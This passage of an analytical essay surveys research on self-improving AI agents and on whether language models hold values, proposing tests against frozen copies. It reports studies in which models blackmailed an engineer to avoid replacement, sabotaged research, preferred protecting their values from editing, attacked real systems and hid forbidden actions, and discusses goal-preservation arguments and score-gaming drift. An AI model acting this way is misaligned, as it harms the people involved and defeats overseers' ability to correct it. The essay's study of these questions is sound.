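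The machine also has to ignore some changes that would help it, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. In practice, the limit is tighter. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or merely confuse the agent, depending on the underlying model and the task, and nobody can prove in advance which it will do.

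A Gödel machine's revisions can be structural, because it may rewrite its proof searcher, and reflexive, because each proof includes the machine's description of its own code. Described at the level of its hardware, however, the machine is in the fixed regime, because the hardware's basic operations never change and the program is just part of what the hardware stores.

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers model agents as finite-state machines, each with a fixed table that gives the next state for every current state and input. They call an agent adaptive if it finds better actions for the same situation, and self-improving if internal changes lead it to the same action sooner. An agent with a large enough fixed table could meet both definitions.

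Self-revision is therefore relative to a level of description as well as a boundary and a period, but it is not arbitrary. Koch requires a rule to be stable enough to tell apart from the passing states around it. A program that stays the same for a million steps and then changes meets this requirement, whatever the hardware is doing. But an investigator has to look inside the system or intervene in it, because a revised rule and a long lookup table can produce the same outward behaviour.

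### Agents that their surroundings can rewrite

In Schmidhuber's design, only the machine rewrites its program, apart from special arrangements for accepting outside proposals. But real agents run on computers that people can unplug, upgrade or reprogram. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) set out to measure intelligence under those conditions.

They build their measure in stages. They begin with an agent that chooses both its next action and its own next program, within limits on time and memory. In the following version the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that the agent will actually run. In the final version the environment does all the computing, so the agent is simply a part of it. The best agent is then the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits, that has the highest value $V$:

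$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's program and memory at step $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces them, given everything so far. The utility $u$ scores the history up to step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on that step.

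Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it scores one point for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting arrangement whose heart lasts longest on average. It may have to dodge the gliders, and it may drift away from its original square, which makes it hard to say where the agent ends.

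The final equation has no term for who made a change. If a passing glider rearranges half the agent and the heart lasts longer as a result, the agent scores as well as if it had rearranged itself. This suits a measure of how well an initial design will fare, but it means that a high score is not evidence of self-revision. The intermediate version is more useful here because an observer could compare the program the agent proposed with the program it got. The more closely the two match, the stronger the case for calling the revision the agent's own.

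### What "sustained" adds

"Sustained" could mean that a change lasts or that the system keeps changing. The man who gives up his phone habit for good may change nothing else for five years. The criterion should require that changes last as long as they are useful and that the system remains able to make more. Requiring continual improvement would be too strict, since learners commonly level off once they are good at a fixed set of tasks. But it isn't enough for changes to last. Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever. That change is provably good and permanent, but it leaves the machine unable to make another.

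Chojecki requires seven consecutive days of improvement for the level called "self-improving AI". A week may be long enough for software that makes a change every hour, but it is too short for the grocery agent, whose milk rule has to work during school holidays and Christmas. Counting the times a change made a difference would be a better measure than counting days.

The gains should also carry over to new tasks. The thermostat that learns its household's schedule fails this test because the schedule doesn't help with anything else. An agent that learns to check old sales figures before ordering stock could pass, since the habit would help in a bakery or a chemist's.

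Chojecki's "maintenance closure" requires a system to keep at least 80 per cent of its baseline score for seven days, without human patches, while testers alter its software environment. A system that never changes could pass if the alterations were mild, so this is a test of staying in working order and only indirectly a test of self-revision. People should still be allowed to give the system advice, just as a teacher can tell a student that an essay is muddled without writing the next one. But if an engineer fixes a rule in the system's files, that should disqualify it.

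A series of revisions can go wrong even if each looked reasonable when the system made it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a paradox in which self-improvement becomes harder to keep from degenerating as it becomes more open-ended. A system might lose old skills, or gradually come to favour changes that only raise its measured score.

### A coefficient of self-improvement

Chojecki also proposes a single number for the rate at which a system improves. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be its overall capability, an index from 0 to 1 that combines ten axes, and let $R$ be the total cost of the resources it has used. The self-improvement coefficient is the gain in capability per unit of resources:

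$$\kappa = \frac{d\mathcal{C}}{dR} \approx \frac{\mathcal{C}_2 - \mathcal{C}_1}{R_2 - R_1}$$

Suppose an agent's index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while it spends \$20,000, then to 0.59 while it spends another \$20,000. The coefficient is $0.06/20 = 0.003$ per thousand dollars in the first period and $0.0015$ in the second. The agent is still improving, but at half the rate.

The formula's main weakness is that it does not control for outside changes. If the model's developer releases a better version halfway through the first period, and the agent runs on it, the agent's index may rise to 0.56 without the agent having revised anything. Chojecki describes the coefficient as growth driven by the agent itself, but the calculation does not separate that growth from outside improvements. The cost term has a similar fault because it includes everything the agent spends, so an agent that does a lot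 of ordinary work will seem to improve more slowly than an otherwise idle one that makes the same changes.

The scale's upper limit is also a problem. For the same money, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives the same coefficient as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first removes a tenth of the remaining shortfall and the second removes half. Chojecki suggests measuring gains on a stretched scale such as $\log(\mathcal{C}/(1-\mathcal{C}))$, on which the two rises are about 0.20 and 0.75.

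A separate part of the same proposal, the self-revision axis, does control for outside changes. It compares a system before and after each revision with a frozen copy over the same period. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new search index and its score goes from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy goes from 0.78 to 0.80. The agent gets credit for the difference between the gains:

$$\Delta \mathcal{C} = (0.84 - 0.78) - (0.80 - 0.78) = 0.04$$

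Chojecki then multiplies this by a factor for how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the agent did without human help. With a factor of 0.9, the revision contributes 0.036.

This axis adds up the gains from successive revisions but counts every loss as zero. Suppose an agent makes ten useless changes by itself, and random variation makes five look like gains of 0.02 and five like losses of 0.02. The total would be 0.10, enough for a full raw score in Chojecki's example. Chojecki also requires testers to undo each change and check that its gain disappears, which should catch many such flukes. Subtracting the losses would be a simpler safeguard.

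### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues based their Darwin Gödel Machine on the Gödel machine, but it tests changes to its code on programming problems instead of proving that they are improvements. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

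On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, and had started making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose among them. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains tapered off early. Another run, which kept no archive and always built on the latest version, also did worse because one bad change hampered all later ones. The successful line of descent on SWE-bench included two dips in performance.

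Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with a different model and on a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The gains carried over to new tasks, although all the tasks were programming.

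These results count as self-revision if the system is defined as the whole run, including its archive and selection procedure. The change is then structural, because the code that does the editing changes. The case is weaker for a single agent in the archive, which produces an altered copy but stays unchanged. The language model does not change. The researchers also fixed the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parents, so the system did not determine what counted as an improvement.

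*Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that better programmers are also better at improving their own programs. That is plausible for a coding agent but not for an agent that writes poetry. In *Hyperagents*, a partly different team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the step that determined what each agent should improve was also hand-written and fixed. They combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that the agent could edit in full. They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

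| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent whose improving part is fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagent clearly beat every version except the one that people had adapted by hand, where the difference could be chance. The rise from 0.00 to 0.71 on paper decisions overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss would be right half the time.

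The most important experiment in the paper closely resembles Koch's transfer test. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents developed on papers and robots produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improving part so that it could not get better during the test. After 50 rounds, the best agents from the experienced improvers scored 0.63, and those from the original improver scored 0.00. Transferring only the improving part gave a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.10. The hyperagents had therefore carried over a way of making improvements. This is the best evidence so far of structural self-revision in an artificial system, again with the system's boundary drawn around the whole run.

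However, the starting agent's failure at grading also came from its answer format, so some of the 0.63 may reflect skill at fixing formats. When hyperagents kept changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, not a significant difference. Earlier experience sped up improvement but did not clearly raise the final level.

The records of these runs also show one hyperagent correcting an error without human help. It had devised its own memory for keeping track of its results. At one point it noted that accuracy on papers had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent because its latest version was accepting 94 per cent of them. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous round and wrote stricter grounds for rejection.

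*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole branches of its family tree of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a software problem. Live-SWE-Agent is closer to what people ordinarily mean by changing oneself, because the running agent changes rather than a copy. Its changes last only if the tools are kept after the problem is solved.

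### Models that write their own lessons

In all these systems the language model's weights stay fixed. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model helps to change its own weights. SEAL gives the model a passage of text and prompts it to write out what follows from the passage, as a student makes notes. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit the notes. An outer training loop rewards the model for notes that lead to better results, so it learns to write more useful ones.

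The researchers tested this by asking the model questions about a passage it could no longer see. A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7 per cent correctly before any adjustment and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself. Its score rose to 39.7 per cent when it trained on its own notes, and to 47.0 per cent after it learned to write better notes. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

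In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from a menu the researchers supplied. Its success rate rose from 20 per cent to 72.5 per cent after it learned how to choose. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the right settings could solve.

SEAL does poorly at sustained self-revision. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, with an update after each, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) traces this to the lack of any check on whether an update does harm, and adds a gate that tests each update and rejects it or scales it down. Such a gate addresses drift, but the researchers choose what it measures.

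If the system is only the model, SEAL is at most a borderline case of self-revision, because the model writes the notes but another program applies them, at a time the researchers chose. If the system includes the training program, each update is a local change, and learning to write better notes is a structural change because it alters how later updates are made. However, that learning happened only during the outer training loop and requires questions with known answers. A model deployed after this training would keep updating its weights, but its method of updating them would stay fixed.

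### AI systems in AI research

AI systems may also help develop their successors. Zweiger and colleagues suggest training a model to write new training text for future models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues leave to future work an agent that rewrites its own language model's training script.

If a company used its own model to help change its training methods, that would count as self-revision for the company as a whole. A copy of the model that ran an experiment would not change its own weights, and only a later model would benefit. To call this self-revision by the model, one would have to treat successive models as a single system, as one might treat the successive agents in an archive. The company would also decide what to train and whether to keep the result.

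Much research consists of building and running experiments of a familiar kind, and a model could do much of that without being able to devise a new training method. A test that asked models to invent such a method would give evidence about whether they could supply a better modification mechanism if someone let them. It would not test self-revision at any boundary, because the models would not be changing themselves.

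Sustained self-revision also requires a system to assess its own changes accurately, since a system that overrates them will keep bad ones. A fixed benchmark protected the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents against this by scoring every version, regardless of how the system that wrote it rated it.

### A test against a frozen copy

The evidence so far suggests how to test a particular system, such as the grocery agent. If the boundary encloses the model, the harness and the notes, a test could run as follows.

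1. *Copy.* On the first day, the testers make several identical copies of the agent. Half of them can change their notes and code. The other half are frozen, which means that they do the same work but the testers restore their original notes and code every night.
2. *Work.* All the copies run similar shops for six months with the same budget. If the developer updates the underlying model, every copy gets the update. Nobody edits a changing copy's files, and the testers count any such repair as a failure.
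3. *Unseen tasks.* Every two months, the testers duplicate each agent and examine the duplicates, so that the exam teaches the originals nothing. The tasks are new to all of them. Some are close to the agent's work, such as stocking a chemist's, and others are further away, such as planning a staff rota.
4. *Practice.* The testers then give each duplicate ten practice rounds at an unfamiliar job and record how quickly it improves.
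5. *Undoing.* They remove the main changes from duplicates of the successful agents and repeat the exam.

If $A$ is the average score of the changing copies and $B$ that of the frozen ones, the gain from self-revision by time $t$ is

$$G_t = (A_t - A_0) - (B_t - B_0).$$

Suppose the changing copies and the frozen copies both start at 50 points. After six months, the changing copies score 62, and the frozen copies score 55 because of a model update. The gain from self-revision is then $12 - 5 = 7$ points. If that gain disappears when the testers undo the agents' changes, those changes caused it.

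If the changing copies start ahead of the frozen ones on a new job but improve at the same rate over the practice rounds, they have probably acquired useful local rules. If they also improve faster, they have probably changed how they learn. Repeating part of the first day's exam would show whether they had lost old skills. The spread among the copies also matters, because the average can rise by 7 points even if one copy in five has collapsed.

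The design has no exact human equivalent, because nobody can reset a person's habits every night. The closest comparison is between people who have spent six months in a job and similar people who have not. It would roughly show how large a gain to expect from an ordinary adult. Without that estimate, there is no sound basis for deciding how many points an artificial system should need.

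## Judging outcomes by values

In the test against frozen copies, the testers decide which results count as better. Value appraisal requires the agent to make that judgment itself, by a standard it holds and acts on. But people who write about AI use "values" in several senses, and in some of these, someone other than the agent does the judging.

### Rewards, formulas and standards

A reward is a signal that a system receives from outside after it acts. Suppose the grocery owner's software sends the agent a score every evening, and the harness keeps whichever pricing habits came before the higher scores. The agent may do very well this way. But if the software breaks and sends a zero every day for a month, the agent has no basis for preferring one week to another, because only the owner's software evaluated the results.

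A utility function inside the agent removes this dependence. The harness might contain a rule that a week is worth its profit in pounds minus 20 for every complaint. A week with £900 profit and ten complaints is then worth 700, and one with £800 profit and one complaint is worth 780, so the agent can tell without help that the second was better. But the rule can mislead the agent when an outcome is one the designer did not foresee. Suppose a trader offers double the price for the whole stock of baby milk during a shortage. Parents who find an empty shelf mostly go elsewhere without complaining, so by this rule the agent should sell.

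An agent could instead apply a broader standard, such as "keep the customers content". It might work out that this covers parents who never complain, and limit everyone to two tins, even though nobody had told it anything about baby milk or traders. General intelligence needs this kind of appraisal because no designer can list every outcome in advance.

Some agents may also be able to question the standard they are given. In November the agent notices that it has kept profits up by splitting the assistant's hours between early morning and late evening. The owner's instruction covers profit and customers but not the assistant's interests. The agent might email the owner about this, or it might start taking her interests into account without asking. Many owners would welcome the email but be alarmed by the unapproved change, so the ability to question a standard needs to be kept separate from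 the freedom to replace it.

"Utility" can also mean something an observer calculates. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers put into an agent, from a descriptive one, which summarises preferences the agent already has. An economist could fit a descriptive function to a shopkeeper's choices even if she never calculates utility herself. Language models have no prescriptive utility function. Developers use rewards to train them, but a deployed model with fixed weights usually receives none, and any standard it has by then comes from past rewards.

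### What makes a standard the agent's own

The shop agent's standards all came from its owner or developer. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that such standards could ever be the agent's own.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a creature can have desires without caring which of them it acts on. Two drug addicts may both crave the drug, while only one also wants to resist the craving. Frankfurt called a creature with no such second-order desires a "wanton". It does whatever it most strongly desires, so it does not act on a standard it has adopted as its own. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority, and adding a third order only repeats the problem. People also tend to value things directly. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell bad fruit is usually judging the sale, not her wish to make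 it. Watson seems right about value appraisal, but questioning a standard may require second-order attitudes.

Charles Taylor made a different distinction, between weak and strong evaluation. A weak evaluator compares options by how much it wants each, as a person might when choosing between two cakes. A strong evaluator also judges some of its wants unworthy. For example, someone tempted to stay silent while a colleague takes the blame may reject the idea as cowardly, even though silence would be easier. Taylor argued that a being that cannot make such judgments can say how much it wants something but not what is good about it, so its choices express appetite rather than values. Owen Flanagan objected that many decent people seldom judge their motives this way, so requiring strong evaluation would exclude them.

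A model's use of the vocabulary of strong evaluation is also a poor guide to how it will act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes models facing a fictional dilemma in which they can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. One refuses because blackmail would betray "basic ethical principles", while another calls it an ethical grey area and chooses it anyway.

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding what happens to people requires having something at stake oneself, and that a computer has nothing at stake. On this view, a computer can only repeat the judgments of better and worse made by people who care. The best reply is to ask what caring is. If it is a feeling, the complaint is about consciousness, which value appraisal does not require. If it is a pattern of conduct, such as noticing threats to a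 thing and giving up other things to protect it, then a computer could have it and researchers can look for it.

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) explains why only organisms might have something at stake. An organism must keep renewing itself from its surroundings or die, so events there are good or bad for it. Bruiger considers a machine without this dependence a tool, and any intelligence it shows derives from the people who design or use it. This view resembles the biological accounts of minimal agency, but Bruiger adds that an organism's cells also maintain themselves, whereas the parts of a self-repairing robot might not.

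This may well explain how norms first arose, but it does not settle which norms a creature can hold now. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger acts on a standard that works against her survival, yet people still consider the standard her own. Humans get most of their standards from natural selection, parents and schools, without choosing them. It is also unclear what dependence would add to an agent's competence. If the shop agent had to pay to recharge its battery, it would have something to lose, but it would be no better at judging ageing strawberries.

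Where a standard came from therefore matters less than what the agent does with it. A new manager who adopts her employer's rule about fresh fruit holds that rule once she applies it unprompted, extends it to cases the employer never mentioned, and keeps to it even when it loses her a sale. The same evidence would show that the shop agent holds a standard. But if the standard is written in the agent's notes, it belongs to the model and notes together, and the model without the notes may hold a different standard.

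### Changing the standard

The hardest case is a change in the evaluation criterion, from $N$ to $N'$. If the agent uses $N$ to justify the change, it is still judging by $N$ and has only found a better way to satisfy it. If it uses some further criterion, one can ask what justifies that criterion, and so on without end. If it uses $N'$ itself, the justification is weak, because nearly any criterion would pass such a test. So it seems that an agent can never change its deepest standard for a reason.

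Koch answers that the agent must hold some criterion fixed each time it judges, but not always the same one, so any criterion can later be judged by a different one. One month the agent might hold fixed the aim of keeping customers content, and reject the complaint count as a measure because unhappy customers often leave without complaining. Another month it might hold fixed a concern for fair treatment, and decide that keeping customers content is too narrow an aim because the assistant matters too.

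That is enough to show that an agent can change its standards for reasons without having an ultimate standard. But it doesn't guarantee where the changes lead, because each one could satisfy the criterion in force at the time and the series could still end at a criterion the agent would have rejected at the start. Koch accepts that any guarantee holds only relative to the criteria that stayed stable during the judgment.

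Koch describes three ways a criterion can change. An agent's surroundings may shift the criterion without the agent deciding to change it. An agent may commit to an experience, such as having a child, that it knows will alter its preferences in ways it cannot predict. An artificial system could also try out a new criterion on a copy of itself, though it would still judge the results by the old one.

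*Value systematization* describes a more gradual route, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose the shop agent has separate rules against selling stale fruit as fresh, hiding price rises and exaggerating discounts. It might replace them all with "never leave a customer with a false belief". The change seems acceptable by the old rules, since each survives as a case of the new one. But the new rule also applies to situations the old ones never covered, such as a customer who wrongly believes that her late husband liked the shop's marmalade. The essay considers this process the most plausible way for an AI system to acquire broad, harmful goals.

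A minimal condition should not require revision of the deepest criterion, because that might exclude everybody. Koch knows of no uncontroversial example of such revision in current AI systems. Even the human evidence is unclear, since a person whose preferences change in therapy may be applying a deeper criterion that has not changed.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 also gave a reason to expect capable agents to resist it. An agent that pursues a goal evaluates a proposed change of goal by the goal it has now. If $U$ is its present utility function and $U'$ the proposed one, it will refuse whenever

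$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] > E[U \mid \text{adopt } U'].$$

An agent deciding whether to change its goal judges both outcomes by the goal it has now. Suppose an agent cares only about how many customers are content. It expects 80 content customers if it keeps that goal and 60 if it switches to caring only about profit. It will refuse to switch, even though its later self would be pleased with the profits. An agent may have reason to switch in some cases, such as when new values would make others more willing to bargain with it. The argument also assumes that the agent is sure of its goal. An agent that suspects its goal is a poor statement of what matters has a reason to let others correct it.

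Geudens (2026) argues in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence* that a system that can revise its plans but never its ends is not generally intelligent. Geudens wants a general intelligence to be able to recognise when its ends are incoherent, destructive, based on false premises or unworthy. An agent can detect incoherence and false premises by ordinary reasoning, and it is fair to expect this of a general intelligence. To judge an end unworthy, however, it would need another standard, and Geudens's proposal does not supply one, so the regress starts again.

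### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Armstrong defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any goal except two kinds. The first kind refers to intelligence itself. For example, an agent that strongly wanted to be less efficient would soon become less intelligent. The second kind is too unwieldy, such as a goal that takes the agent twenty years to check.

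One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Its method favours no particular goal. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with its powers trying to design the best real-world machine for a given goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to hold that there is some goal for which neither this designer nor a highly motivated human society with a million years to try could succeed. Armstrong also points out that human goals already range from sainthood to serial murder.

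The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued, by contrast, that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them and cannot consistently deny other agents the same right. If this argument worked, no fully rational agent could have cruel goals. Its weak step is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. For example, a burglar can want a window to be unlocked without thinking that anyone has a duty to leave it unlocked.

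The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are common. Developers aim at a small range of goals, and the models they produce may well have similar ones. But a definition has to account for what is possible, so value appraisal can require a system to have values but can't require them to be good. An agent that systematically overcharged customers who were bad at arithmetic, and found ingenious ways to do it in unforeseen situations, would meet the condition. A definition that excluded this agent would also have to exclude clever human swindlers.

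### Preferences fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

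They then looked for scores that would account for the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

$d$ is the gap between the two means relative to how much the utilities vary, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn that gap into a probability. Suppose a model prefers clean water for a village to a new museum roof in 84 of 100 trials, and the roof to the parrot in 69 of 100. For simplicity, let every variance be one half, so the denominator is 1. Since $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$, the water must score 1 more than the roof, and the roof 0.5 more than the parrot. Setting the parrot at 0 gives 0.5 for the roof and 1.5 for the water.

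These scores predict that the model will prefer the water to the parrot in about 93 of 100 trials, because $\Phi(1.5) \approx 0.93$. Nobody has tested this choice yet. If the prediction holds, the three preferences are coherent. If the model picks the parrot more often than the water, no scores could fit all three preferences, whatever the variances.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a loop in which the model preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time. The more strongly larger models held a preference, the lower they ranked futures in which that preference had flipped. A model protecting its goals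 would produce this pattern, although the researchers state that the pattern does not show models actively resisting a change.

Their most startling estimate is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this from a fitted curve, not from a trade the model made. They fitted $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$ and calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. A logarithmic curve turns small gaps in utility into large ratios. If $a_X = 1$ for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in $b_X$ gives a ratio of ten to one, but half that gap gives about three to one. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the preference better than its size.

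### Preferences that change with the task

Models' preferences shift with wording. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking a moral question in several phrasings exposes inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes tests that describe the same medical programme either as saving some people or as letting the others die. People's choices also change with this kind of reframing, so it would be unfair to require perfect consistency from a machine.

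Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the task affects models' choices much more than the phrasing does. They gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. For one model's preferences between countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording did so in 3 of 30.

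They then repeated a smaller version of the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks, and for the typical pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was about two and a half times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's values from being edited above preventing a death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none when the task was a news article.

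A person writing a Reddit post may also express views that she thinks suit Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The instability is still a reason not to treat any one ranking as the model's standard. Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because the answers models gave without a task were among those that differed most from the rest.

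### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking of outcomes might not influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted a ranking for each model, and these rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each request described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version promised an outcome the model ranked high, and the other promised one it ranked low. A panel of language models compared the results without seeing the promises.

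| What differed between the two requests | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the researchers urged them to, and the judges noticed the improvement. Offering the models a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites studies consistent with this result, in which models' stated values often differ from their choices in concrete situations.

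Haugeland might take the result as confirmation that the models do not care about what they rank highly, but an agent can have values and still work equally hard for every cause, as a conscientious translator does whoever gets the prize money. A model may also not treat a promise in a prompt as credible. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that an aversion to harm affects their conduct even though the finer ranking does not. That aversion may be quite specific, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. An agent's choices when it has to give something up are a better measure of its values than its effort.

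### Teaching reasons

Training experiments give some evidence about whether a standard can extend to new cases. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had found that, in fictional scenarios, their Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal or avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it still did this.

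| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Users' dilemmas, in which the model gives advice | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone taught the model little, even when the dilemmas were much like those in the test. Explanations helped far more. The last result is the most interesting because the model never faces a dilemma in those examples. Instead, it advises a user who asks for help, perhaps with a copyright dispute. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas, and it also improved behaviour on a broader audit. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account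 of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

Advising someone else and acting under threat of shutdown have little in common on the surface, so a model that carries a standard over from one to the other roughly meets the requirement for value appraisal. The standard still counts even though the developers supplied it. A more serious doubt is whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model plays. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even later models answered questions about "your" beliefs differently from questions about Claude's.

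Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They found that the benefits lasted through further training with rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with a different set of documents, whose effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to realistic tests. The two companies used different models and texts, so the findings do not contradict each other, but success with one set of documents does not guarantee success with another.

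Anthropic's assessment had become more cautious by December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training of this kind often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Teaching reasons seems to work better than teaching examples, but it does not reliably produce a standard that the model applies in every context.

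### A test of appraisal in action

A test for the grocery agent could start by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as £200 more profit or ten regular customers who can trust the date on the milk. The testers would fit scores to half of the answers and check whether those scores predicted the other half. They would then repeat the choices while the agent did different jobs, such as drafting a report to the owner or writing a notice for the window. Any preference that reverses between jobs is too unstable to guide action, so the testers would record it as a failure of stability and drop it from the next stage.

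The testers would use the remaining preferences to predict what the agent should do. In a simulated shop, they would make the same outcomes depend on its decisions, without asking about its preferences or sending it any scores. The more profitable option should always be the one the agent ranked lower, so that following its standard means giving up profit. Some of the situations should be ones that neither the owner nor the developer had considered. If 80 of 100 preferences stay the same after the change of jobs and the agent acts on 60 of those, it has followed its standard three times out of four. An agent that cared only about profit would score 0 out of 80, and one that chose at random would score about 40.

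The testers could also copy the agent, edit any standard in the copy's notes, and run the shop again. If the copy's decisions stay the same, the standard that guides the agent is probably in the model's weights. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a model's utilities from its internal activity, but finding a value there does not show that the model uses it. The testers would also have to alter that activity and see whether the agent's decisions changed to match.

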